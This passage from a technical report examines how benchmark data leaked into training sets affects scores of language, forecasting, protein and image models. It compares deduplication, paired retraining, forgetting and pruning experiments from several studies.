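Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested the effect of removing a large amount of data without removing whole subjects. They trained language models of eight sizes on the Pile, then trained all eight again, with the same architectures, on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Removing the duplicates cut the corpus by 38%, from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the second set went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times.

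The table gives the accuracy of the deduplicated model minus that of the original, in percentage points.

| Test | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | +0.7 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| PIQA | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | +1.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
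| WinoGrande | −3.6 | −3.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −1.2 | +2.2 | +2.1 |

Biderman and colleagues concluded that deduplicating the training data had no clear benefit. Most of the score gaps between models trained with and without deduplication are below two points, and on three of the four tests, which version scores higher changes with model size. The largest gaps are on WinoGrande, where the smallest models were barely better than guessing.

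LAMBADA is the exception, since the deduplicated model did better at every size, by 0.9 points on average. If the gaps were independent and due only to chance, all eight would have the same sign about once in 128 tries. But models of every size were trained on their data in the same order, so one lucky order could have helped several of them. Each size was also trained only once on each corpus.

For some models, the stopping point affected scores at least as much as the duplicates did. The original 160-million-parameter model scored 36.8% on LAMBADA after about 93,000 steps but 32.8% at the end of training. This four-point drop is nearly three times the final gap between the original and deduplicated versions.

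These results are reassuring about changing the amount of data, but less so about removing leaked benchmark data. Deduplication leaves one copy of a document in place, so the model can still learn from it. An evaluator who removes a benchmark's data has to delete every copy, and may delete most of what the corpus contains on the benchmark's subject.

Biderman and colleagues also tried a much narrower change, repeating the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it, while performance on LAMBADA held up. Even a small data change can therefore have a large effect on a particular test if it removes or alters the data that the test depends on.

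### Twenty-five corpora

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three seeds for each combination, making 1,050 models, although only the billion-parameter models have three complete runs. The corpora include well-known web collections, filtered versions of them and blends of two collections. Four are copies of a corpus called Dolma, each with different material removed: code; code and mathematics; text from Reddit; or Flan, a collection of worked tasks. These four are the closest parallels to a leak-free corpus, and the models are public, so an evaluator could use them to study the effect of deleting a whole source.

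For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as two points on most tasks. The difference between two models trained on the same corpus would then have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between the two versions of Pythia.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the gaps between these corpora with random variation. For each test, it divided the gap between the best and worst corpus by the standard deviation of scores across the last few checkpoints of a run. This standard deviation takes less compute to measure than variation between seeds. In a separate set of 20 models, tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds, but the two kinds of variation may differ in size.

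The table shows this ratio for billion-parameter models. It also shows how often the better of two corpora at 150 million parameters was still better at 1 billion. Random guessing would pick the better corpus half the time.

| Test | Widest gap ÷ noise | Pairs in the same order at both sizes |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 27.9 | 68% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 11.8 | 74% |
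| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 89% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 6.6 | 83% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 4.2 | 73% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 77% |

The ratios exaggerate the typical effect of changing the corpus because they use the two most extreme of 25 results. If all 25 corpora were equally good, chance alone would produce a range of about 3.9 standard deviations. The ratio on PIQA is barely higher, at 4.2, but the ranking held in 73% of pairs, which suggests some real differences. On ARC-Easy, the choice of corpus clearly mattered much more than noise.

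Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for larger models in about 80% of pairs, judged by the average score on ten tests. An evaluator could therefore use small models to estimate reasonably well whether a data change helps or hurts a large one. But correcting a benchmark score requires the size of the gap, which a ranking doesn't give. The researchers also saw the corpora's performance curves cross frequently as models grew, though they could not always tell a real crossing from noise. They set hyperparameters by model size rather than by corpus, so some of the gaps may partly reflect settings that suited one corpus better than another.

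Heineman and colleagues got steadier results by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This raised the share of pairs in the same order from 46% to 77% on GSM8K, and from 77% to 84% on the average of all 30 tests. Forecasting benchmarks may already have this advantage, because their error measures are continuous.

Replacing an entire corpus can matter more than changing the model recipe. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that combined model recipes and corpora from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The runs were small. The corpora also differed far more than a corpus containing benchmark data and its cleaned version would,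 so the result is more relevant to evaluators who can't obtain the original corpus and must build a substitute.

### Real and artificial data in forecasting models

A rebuilt forecasting corpus may lack the developer's artificial series. When Wen and colleagues trained their transformer without artificial and blended series, its scaled error on GIFT-Eval rose by 11%, from 0.714 to 0.790, with no leak of benchmark data involved. When they trained it on artificial series alone, the error was 0.832.

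How much missing data worsens a model's score also depends on the architecture and on the kind of artificial data. FlowState, a much smaller model with a different architecture, scored 0.726 after training only on GIFT-Eval's real pretraining data. A version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial data scored 0.720, far better than the transformer's 0.832, but its developers generated their artificial series differently.

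The following table compares scaled errors on all 97 GIFT-Eval tests with those on the 74 tests unaffected by the leak in Wen and colleagues' blended data.

| Model and training data | All 97 tests | 74 unaffected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, leaky mixture | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| Transformer, clean mixture | 0.714 | 0.692 |
| Chronos-2, usual corpus | 0.698 | 0.676 |
| Chronos-2, artificial data only | 0.720 | 0.701 |

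Removing all the real data from Chronos-2's training raised its error by about 3% overall and slightly more on the 74 tests that weren't leaked. If the real data had helped mainly through the 23 leaked tests, the increase should have been smaller on the other 74. This comparison is only suggestive, because Wen and colleagues identified the leaked tests for their own mixture, not Chronos-2's. But the overlap is probably similar, because Chronos-2 also trained on the original Chronos data, from which the blended series came.

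The transformer's results make it possible to separate part of the leak effect from the other data changes. The clean version's error was 2.6% higher than the leaky version's over all 97 tests and 1.5% higher on the 74 unaffected ones. The benchmark uses geometric averages, so the ratio on the 23 leaked tests is

$$\left(\frac{1.026^{97}}{1.015^{74}}\right)^{1/23}\approx 1.06.$$

The clean model was therefore about 6% worse on the leaked tests. If the other data changes also raised its error by 1.5% on those tests, they account for about a quarter of the gap, and the leak accounts for the remaining 4% to 5%. Rounding in the published averages makes these figures uncertain by about a percentage point, and there was only one run of each version.

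Wen and colleagues suggest that the leaky data improved the model's general ability, since it also helped on the unaffected tests. This is plausible, but the extra blended series in the leaky mixture could have helped even if none of them had leaked. The 4% to 5% estimate also combines recall of the leaked series with general knowledge gained from them, and comparing the two groups of tests cannot separate these effects.

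### Familiar subjects in new data

A model cannot recall test data recorded after it was trained, but it can still use its general knowledge. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared thirteen forecasting methods on data from 1 January 2026 onwards. Six were pretrained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families, all released before that date. The others were four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. The test series covered Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates.

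TimesFM's developers say Wikipedia page views make up most of its training corpus, with about 100 billion data points up to late 2023. The researchers ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared the two TimesFM models with the three Chronos models. The TimesFM models ranked better by an average of 0.53 places on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places on the other four subjects. All the models forecast the same series, so the difficulty of a series can't by itself explain the advantage.

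Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call this familiarity, and it is different from leakage. A model can learn from years of page views that interest in a topic rises suddenly and then fades, and this pattern still holds in 2026. Indirect leakage depends on information from the test period, which no model released before 2026 could have had.

The difference of 0.44 places is statistically significant but small. The reported effect size means a randomly chosen Wikipedia series would favour TimesFM more than a randomly chosen series on another subject about 56% of the time, not counting ties. The average errors are less consistent. TimesFM-3's error was 6% lower than Chronos-2's on daily page views and 3% lower on weekly ones, but the two were almost equal on monthly ones. The 1,500 Wikipedia series may also be less independent than the significance test assumes, since one news event can affect many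 pages.

The estimate could be too low, because Chronos also trained on web traffic. The comparison is therefore probably between models with more and less exposure to the subject, and a model with none might do worse. The estimate could also be too high, because the TimesFM models may be better at page views due to their architecture. The electricity results count against a simple link between familiarity and skill. Chronos trained on electricity data, but the best pretrained model's average error on the Danish series was 10.6% higher than that of Theta, a classical method. The researchers acknowledge that they found an association and did not demonstrate a cause.

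If familiarity does improve forecasts, the score of a model retrained without the subject will understate the released model's ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a released model has an error of 0.70 on a page-view benchmark that leaked into its training. Recall lowered its error by 0.03, and general knowledge of page views lowered it by another 0.04. The evaluator deletes all page views and retrains. The new model loses both benefits, but the larger share of other data lowers its error by 0.01, so its error is 0.76. On new page views, the released model loses only the benefit of recall, so its error is 0.73.

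Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi are more concerned with the opposite problem. Developers present zero-shot scores as evidence that a model can forecast unfamiliar series, but public benchmarks cover many of the same subjects as public training data. A good average score may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model will forecast, for example, a factory's private sensor readings. Even a complete search for leaked test data would find nothing wrong with a test on page views from 2026. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that benchmarks should hold out whole subjects as well as dates, which requires developers to disclose what they trained on.

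Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of a score. Someone forecasting page views should want the released model's knowledge of page views to count. For someone whose data is unlike anything in the training corpus, a model retrained without the benchmark's subject is probably a better guide, although its score is not an estimate of the released checkpoint's clean score.

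### How much data an evaluator can safely remove

The effect of a deletion depends both on its share of the whole corpus, $w$, and on the share of related data that it removes, $v$. If training stays the same length, the number of related examples changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1-v}{1-w}.$$

In the traffic corpus at the start of this section, the leaked dataset is 1% of all examples and one thirtieth of the traffic examples. Deleting it reduces the number of traffic examples from 3 million to 2.93 million. Deleting half of the traffic data reduces the number to 1.76 million.

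To turn these numbers into errors, suppose for illustration that the error on traffic tests is proportional to the number of traffic examples raised to the power −0.1. Deleting the leaked dataset would then raise the error by about 0.2%, apart from any loss of recall. Deleting half the traffic data would raise it by about 5%, as much as the leak effect estimated from Wen and colleagues' results. The formula does not hold when no traffic data remains, because the model can still learn something useful from other subjects.

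Under the same assumption, deleting a tenth of the corpus changes the error on a test by only 1% if none of the deleted text is related to the test. Changing the error by 4% or 5% would require deleting more than a third. Repeating the remaining data helps, though probably less than adding new data, so the real effect may be smaller still. The Pythia results fit this, since removing 38% of the tokens as duplicates changed most scores very little.

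Removing about 1% of the training examples is therefore unlikely to change the score as much as a leak that improves it by several percent, provided that most of the related data remains. If the deletion removes a third or more of the related data, the two effects can be similar in size. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed exponent, and much smaller deletions can match the effect of a leak that improves the score by only 1%.

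Moirai's leaked transport data was probably below these limits, because it was a tiny part of the corpus and other five-minute traffic data remained. Worse traffic forecasting in general is therefore unlikely to explain the widest gaps on Loop Seattle, although the unpublished sampling weights leave some doubt. An evaluator can check by testing both models on traffic data that neither was trained on. If the retrained model is also worse there, some of its higher error on the benchmark probably comes from being worse at forecasting traffic in general.

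## Experiments that train the leaking and the clean model side by side

An evaluator can avoid most differences in data and settings by training two new models instead of one. In paired retraining, one team trains a leaking model and a clean model with the same recipe and amount of data, ideally with several seeds. The GIFT-Eval comparison was unpaired, because Salesforce had trained the original Moirai earlier. Most paired experiments use language models, and they usually add test questions to a clean corpus instead of removing them from a leaking one.

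### What cancels within a pair

Let $K$ be the leaked data, $N$ neutral data of the same length and $R$ the rest of the corpus. One model trains on $R$ and $K$, and the other on $R$ and $N$. With $n$ pairs, the estimated leak effect is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(R\cup N,h,s_i)-L(R\cup K,h,s_i)\big].$$

Both models use recipe $h$, so the recipe term is zero, even if $h$ is a poor copy of the released model's recipe. The other data changes shrink to whatever effect $N$ has. Run-to-run variation remains. If the two models' errors have standard deviations $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_N$ across seeds, and correlation $\rho$ between runs that share a seed, the estimate has variance

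$$\frac{\sigma_K^2+\sigma_N^2-2\rho\,\sigma_K\sigma_N}{n}.$$

Training more pairs always reduces this variance. Sharing a seed helps only if a seed that raises one model's score tends to raise the other's.

The neutral data that replaces the benchmark in the clean model's training set also affects the comparison. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained language models on five random samples from each of three web corpora, and samples from the same corpus gave similar accuracy. But when they kept only the documents whose vocabulary most resembled a set of tests, accuracy on those tests rose. Random text from the original corpus is therefore close to neutral. If the evaluator instead replaces the benchmark with clean data on the same subject, the clean model keeps more general knowledge of that subject, and the difference between the two models'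 scores mainly measures recall of the leaked items.

Paired retraining also gives a better estimate of the released checkpoint's clean score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the released model has an error of 0.70, the clean retrained model 0.76, and its leaking counterpart 0.73. The leak lowers the retrained model's error by 0.03, so the released model's clean score is about 0.73. The other 0.03 of the gap between the released model and the clean retrained one comes from the evaluator's recipe, other differences in the data, or luck. This estimate doesn't require the retrained models to forecast as well as the released one, but it does require the leak to help them about as much as it helps the released model.

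### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on educational web pages mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They varied the size of the leak by changing the number of copies, from none to 3,162. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters. For each model size, the team kept the total number of training tokens constant by filling the rest with web text.

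A single copy was enough to lower the models' loss on the test solutions. To judge the size of this effect, the team fitted a curve to the clean models' losses and extrapolated it to unlimited computing power, which gave a floor of 3.594 nats per token. Almost all the models trained on even one copy were below this floor. However, the curve was fitted to only five small models, and a loss of 3.594 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 36 equally likely tokens, so much larger clean models would probably do better. The result is good evidence that one copy matters at this scale, but weak evidence that a leak lowers loss more than unlimited computing power would.

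Unlike the loss, the share of problems that the models solved stayed near the clean models' level up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. A model has to write out a whole solution to get credit, so it can become much better at predicting the text without solving more problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, even heavily contaminated models solved almost none of them, so the gains came from recall. Forecasting errors are continuous, like the loss, so a leak too small to raise the share of solved problems may still affect a forecasting benchmark.

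The larger doses were far from realistic. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and one copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens. A hundred copies therefore made up about 21% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's, displacing that much ordinary text. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, so the variation across seeds is unknown, although the loss results were consistent across sizes.

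### Standard and perturbed models in Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with larger models and smaller doses. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each size on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Each combination had a standard version and a "perturbed" version, whose corpus also contained book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random how often to insert each item, from never to 256 times.

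They placed each item between two existing documents and trimmed the training sequence to its usual length, so both models in a pair saw almost the same text in the same order. The insertions made up 0.08% of the shorter corpus and 0.016% of the longer one. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted material, because hidden copies would have contaminated the standard models.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one insertion was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag (completing a passage) and PIQA (physical reasoning). MATH required many more, probably because the other three tests are easier to answer from partial memory. On HellaSwag and PIQA, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones. With the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. It was stronger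 in the larger models.

The leak seldom helped with questions that the team had held back from the same tests. Accuracy on those questions rose slightly on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag, but fell on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference. When Wei and colleagues leaked WinoGrande questions in one format and tested the models on them in another, the models did worse than on questions they had never seen. A leak can therefore lower a score if its format differs from the benchmark's.

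Tests whose questions were not inserted into the training data show how closely the two models match apart from the leak. At 1 billion parameters, the standard and perturbed models scored within two percentage points of each other on LogiQA, SciQ and both sets of ARC science questions. On WSC, another pronoun test, the perturbed model was five points worse after 100 billion tokens and four points better after 500 billion. This reversal looks like chance, so a single pair of models can't reliably measure a leak effect of a few points on a test that noisy.

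Wei and colleagues could partly avoid this problem by comparing inserted and held-back questions within one model, which removes chance effects shared by all the questions. Repeating the pairs would have taken a lot of computing time. Each 1-billion-parameter model took about 1,130 GPU hours for 100 billion tokens, and each 8-billion-parameter model took about 7,620.

### Whether models forget leaked questions

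In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also compared leaked and held-back questions within one model. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in training and held back 10,000 others. They also removed near-duplicates, because a leaked question could otherwise give away the answer to a held-back one. The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends.

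| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

For the 774-million-parameter model, four copies raised accuracy by almost 16 points. Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy could add as much as 3 points, even though a copy of 10,000 questions is about 0.003% of that model's training data. In preliminary runs, one copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, which was within their margin of error.

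Longer training weakened the effect. With 12 copies of each leaked question, the smallest model had an 18-point advantage on those questions when it trained on twice the recommended number of tokens. At 15 times the recommended number, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero at the 90% level. In another run, the team inserted all the leaked questions between one and two times the recommended number. After further training on clean data equal to five times the recommended number, the model did no better on the leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on the others.

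This forgetting depended on new data. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens for the rest of the run, the model kept some of its advantage. This matters for forecasting models, which often train on the same series more than once. Based on its published settings, Chronos would have drawn each of its 10 million blended series between four and five times on average. That is much less repetition than in the experiment, but it means the model could have seen a leaked series at many points in training.

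The timing of the leak also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the extra text during only one half or one quarter of training. The model given the text only in the first quarter had not retained it by the end, while the model given it only in the last quarter retained more than the one given it throughout. Bordt and colleagues also found the weakest effect for questions that came early on average, but they found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training. The difference may arise because their questions fell at random points in a run, whereas Wei and colleagues put every copy into one period.

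Bordt and colleagues then tested larger models by continuing to train OLMo-7B, an open language model, from an intermediate checkpoint. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data raised average accuracy by 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had fallen by 87%, to about 2 points. A 1-billion-parameter version lost its gain in the same way but over fewer tokens, roughly in proportion to its size.

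They could not afford to repeat this at the largest scales, so they used weight decay to estimate forgetting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If its strength is $\lambda$ and the learning rate is $\eta_i$, the share of an update made at step $t$ that remains at step $T$ is

$$\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)\approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}\eta_i\Big).$$

By this estimate, the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had almost vanished by the end. The same is true of the first 10% of training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. The formula covers only an update's direct contribution, but a leaked batch also changes every later update. Still, in experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was faster than the formula predicted at all four strengths of weight decay.

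The same formula suggests much less forgetting in a model like Chronos. Its learning rate fell from 0.001 to zero over 200,000 steps, so the rates at all steps add up to about 100. If its weight decay were 0.01, about 37% of the first update would remain at the end of training.

Some released models have memorized leaked test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested pretrained models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving those items no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the models' ranking. These models may have seen the items late in training or many times. Given these results, an evaluator can't assume that a long training run has erased a leak.

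### Stock indices and the Madrid metro

The best paired evidence for forecasting models concerns indirect leakage. In the stock index experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the overlapping models were trained on index data that continued through 2020. Their average error on the S&P 500 up to the first of May was about 190, compared with 217 for the clean models.

Across the ten seeds, the average gap in error is 26.7 points, with a standard deviation of 32.0, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 50 points. The overlap therefore reduced the error by somewhere between 2% and 23%. This is reasonable evidence that the leak helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

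Sharing a seed didn't reduce the noise here, since the errors of the two models in a pair had a correlation of about −0.2. One likely reason is that Meyer and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each seed and corpus. With one seed, the clean model had five layers and a learning rate of about 0.0006, while the overlapping model had two layers and a learning rate of about 0.012. The recipe term therefore doesn't cancel within each pair. It might cancel on average if the tuning worked equally well on both corpora, but the team tuned the clean models on index data from late 2019 and the overlapping models on data from late 2020.

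To keep the amount of data almost equal, the researchers moved the index data forward by a year, so the overlapping models gained 2020 but also lost 2015. Losing 2015 probably matters less than adding the crash, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

After May 1, the average errors were almost identical, at 108.3 without the overlap and 108.7 with it, but the standard deviation was 39 for models trained with the overlap and 21 for the clean models. In individual pairs, the error of the model trained with the overlap ranged from 36% lower to 61% higher than that of the clean model. An evaluator who trained only one pair could have concluded that the leak was very helpful or very harmful, although it made almost no difference on average.

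Rodrigo and Ortiz found a larger effect in their Madrid metro experiment, a 43% reduction in error, but the conditions were unusually favourable for leakage. Nearly all the training series recorded travel in the same region, so the same holidays and working days would have affected both them and the metro. In the stock experiment, only seven of the 484 training series carried information about the test period, and they contributed about 1,600 of some 206,000 observations from that period.

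The overlapping Madrid model also had more training data, because the clean version's data ended earlier. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra data rather than the overlap in dates. Meyer and colleagues also report only one error value for each model, without an interval. For these reasons, the 43% fall is better evidence of how large indirect leakage can be than of its usual size.

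### Applying a pair's result to a released model

Comparing a leaking model with its clean counterpart measures the effect of the leak for that training recipe and model size. To apply the result to a released checkpoint, an evaluator has to assume that the leak helped that checkpoint about as much. How much it helped depends on the checkpoint's size and on how often and when the leaked data appeared during training.

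All three groups that inserted tests into pretraining data found that more copies strengthened the leak's effect and more clean data weakened it. An evaluator who trains a smaller pair of models should therefore try to match both the number of copies and their share of the training examples. Matching both is impossible if the new corpus is much smaller, and the experiments don't provide a formula for converting one into the other.

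Extrapolating across model sizes is harder. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies gave an advantage of 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. When they increased the data in proportion to the model, the advantage levelled off at about 16 points for the two largest models. The two OLMo models also had similar forgetting curves, which supports extrapolation at least across their nearly sixfold difference in size. None of these experiments went beyond 8 billion parameters, but many forecasting models are smaller, so an evaluator can often train both the leaking and the clean model at full size.

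Outsiders seldom know when a released model was trained on the leaked data. They can estimate a range for the leak's effect by training one pair of models with the leak early and another with it late. Planting new data in the released checkpoint itself avoids the difference in size, but puts the leak at the end of training. Fine-tuning after the leak can also change its effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test. It raised the loss of models trained on more copies, apparently because those models forgot some of the leaked solutions.

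Even a fixed number of repetitions can have quite different effects. Singh gave two language models the same number of exposures to the facts behind a set of coding questions, with these results:

| Model | Database questions (95% interval) | Python questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +3.2 points (2.8 to 3.7) | +7.2 points (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.7 points (9.9 to 11.5) | +4.3 points (3.0 to 5.6) |

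The larger model gained more on one kind of question and less on the other. Singh concludes that no universal correction for contamination exists. But the adapters' strength also varied between the four cases, and the two largest gains came from the two strongest settings, so part of the difference may come from the settings rather than the models or questions. The models also saw the leaked data in fine-tuning, which includes little other data, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a leak in pretraining would raise scores.

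Little direct evidence supports the assumption that a leak effect carries over between forecasting models. The stock index and Madrid experiments involve indirect leakage in small models, and the evidence on dose and forgetting comes from text models. An evaluator could test the assumption by training leaking and clean pairs at two or three sizes, with different shares of leaked data. If the leak lowers the error by 3% to 5% in every pair, it is reasonable to apply that range to the released model. If the effect ranges from 1% to 15%, the evaluator needs to know much more about how the developer trained the released model.

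## Leak-free retraining in protein structure, image recognition and finance

Researchers in other fields also train models without particular data and use them to judge better-known models. The retrained model matches the released one most closely when the original developers train it, as they did with the protein model AlphaFold 3. Academic researchers have retrained the image model CLIP on a public corpus, and finance researchers have built models trained only on data available before each forecast.

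### AlphaFold 3 with an earlier data cutoff

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, trained it on experimentally measured structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by 30 September 2021. They also wanted to test it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins, each with a small molecule (a ligand) bound to it. The archive released these structures from 2021 onwards, so some fell within the training period. The team therefore trained a separate model with a cutoff of 30 September 2019.

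They say this model has an identical architecture and a similar training schedule, and differs only in its cutoff date. The earlier date also applied to the known structures that the model can consult when making a prediction. One sentence in the methods gives the PoseBusters cutoff as 2021, but this is almost certainly a slip, because the rest of the article gives 2019.

A prediction succeeds if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's atoms and their measured positions is less than 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres). Course materials from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, give AlphaFold 3's success rate as 76%. AlphaFold 3 beat Vina, a classical program that starts from the solved protein structure, by a margin that chance in the choice of test structures would produce about twice in ten trillion tries. That calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and the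 evaluation's five seeds don't measure it either, because they are random draws from one trained model.

The recipe term is small when the original team retrains the model with its own code. During development, some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving, so the developers adjusted how often each kind of data appeared and chose the final checkpoint by a weighted average of many measures. They could repeat these steps for the second model, whereas an outside team would have had only pseudocode and tables of hyperparameters to work from. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) announced the release of inference code six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, but that code can only run a trained model, not train a new one.

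The other data changes are probably larger. The earlier cutoff removed two years of structures, although only the last nine months could have included PoseBusters structures. If training on the other fifteen months improves ligand placement in general, the retrained model's score understates the standard model's clean score. The training data also included structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3 (2022). If the 2019 version used the same predictions, they could have given it some information from later structures, though probably not much about ligands.

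An early cutoff also leaves older structures of the same or similar proteins in the training data. Abramson and colleagues did not filter PoseBusters for this similarity, but they reported separate results for proteins with low, moderate and high similarity to the training set.

The main article does not compare the two AlphaFold 3 models on shared test data, but one could. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* uses a later version of PoseBusters with 308 structures and tests the standard model only on the 130 deposited after September 2021. Neither model trained on those 130, so they could serve as the clean tests. Taking the gap between the two models' scores on the other 178 structures and subtracting the gap on these 130 would give an estimate of the leak effect without further training.

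Chai-1, a model from an outside team, provides a rough check on how much the training recipe matters. It largely follows AlphaFold 3's design and training strategy, with a training-data cutoff of 12 January 2021. EMBL-EBI reports a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, close to the retrained AlphaFold 3's 76%. With 428 structures, however, sampling error alone puts a margin of about four percentage points on the 76% figure. Chai-1 also takes extra input from a protein language model and had fifteen more months of training data, so the similar scores could come from differences whose effects cancel out.

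### CLIP without close matches to the test images

CLIP models recognise drawings and paintings of objects far better than models trained only on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) tested whether close matches to the test images in CLIP's training data explain this. The paper found that LAION-400M, the public corpus used to train one of the OpenCLIP reproductions, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of about 51,000 drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

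Removing only duplicates would have left many other close matches, so the researchers used ImageNet to set the limit. They measured the similarity of two images, $s$, by comparing the vectors that an existing CLIP model produces for them, which reflect both content and style. They then removed a LAION image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z),$$

where $z$ ranges over ImageNet's training images. After this pruning, no LAION image is closer to a test image than ImageNet's own closest match.

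The team added ImageNet's training images to a deduplicated LAION corpus of about 200 million images. They used a paired design, training one model on the full corpus and others on pruned versions, all with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of the six test sets.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | ObjectNet (unusual views) |
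|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-V2 (photographs) | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.5 | 72.6 | 45.3 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 percentage points. Each corpus had only one training run, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the four models whose training sets lost fewer than 400,000 images all scored between 49.6% and 50.5% on sketches. The 1.3-point rise on ObjectNet after pruning for ImageNet-V2 is probably noise, since that pruning removed only 0.14% of the images.

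The smaller corpus is also an unlikely explanation. In separate runs, the researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, either at random or starting with those most similar to a test set. Accuracy fell much faster when the most similar images went first. A corpus of 100 million images, made by discarding those least like the six test sets, gave an average accuracy of 50.7%, the same as the deduplicated corpus of 200 million. The researchers did not run the exact control, which would have been to remove 8.3 million images at random, but accuracy on photographs hardly changed after the pruning.

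The researchers expected an ImageNet-trained model as accurate on photographs as the pruned CLIP model to score about 14% on sketches, based on the usual relationship between the two scores. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.8%. They concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage and that the model learns more general features from its large and varied data.

### Removing a whole style of image

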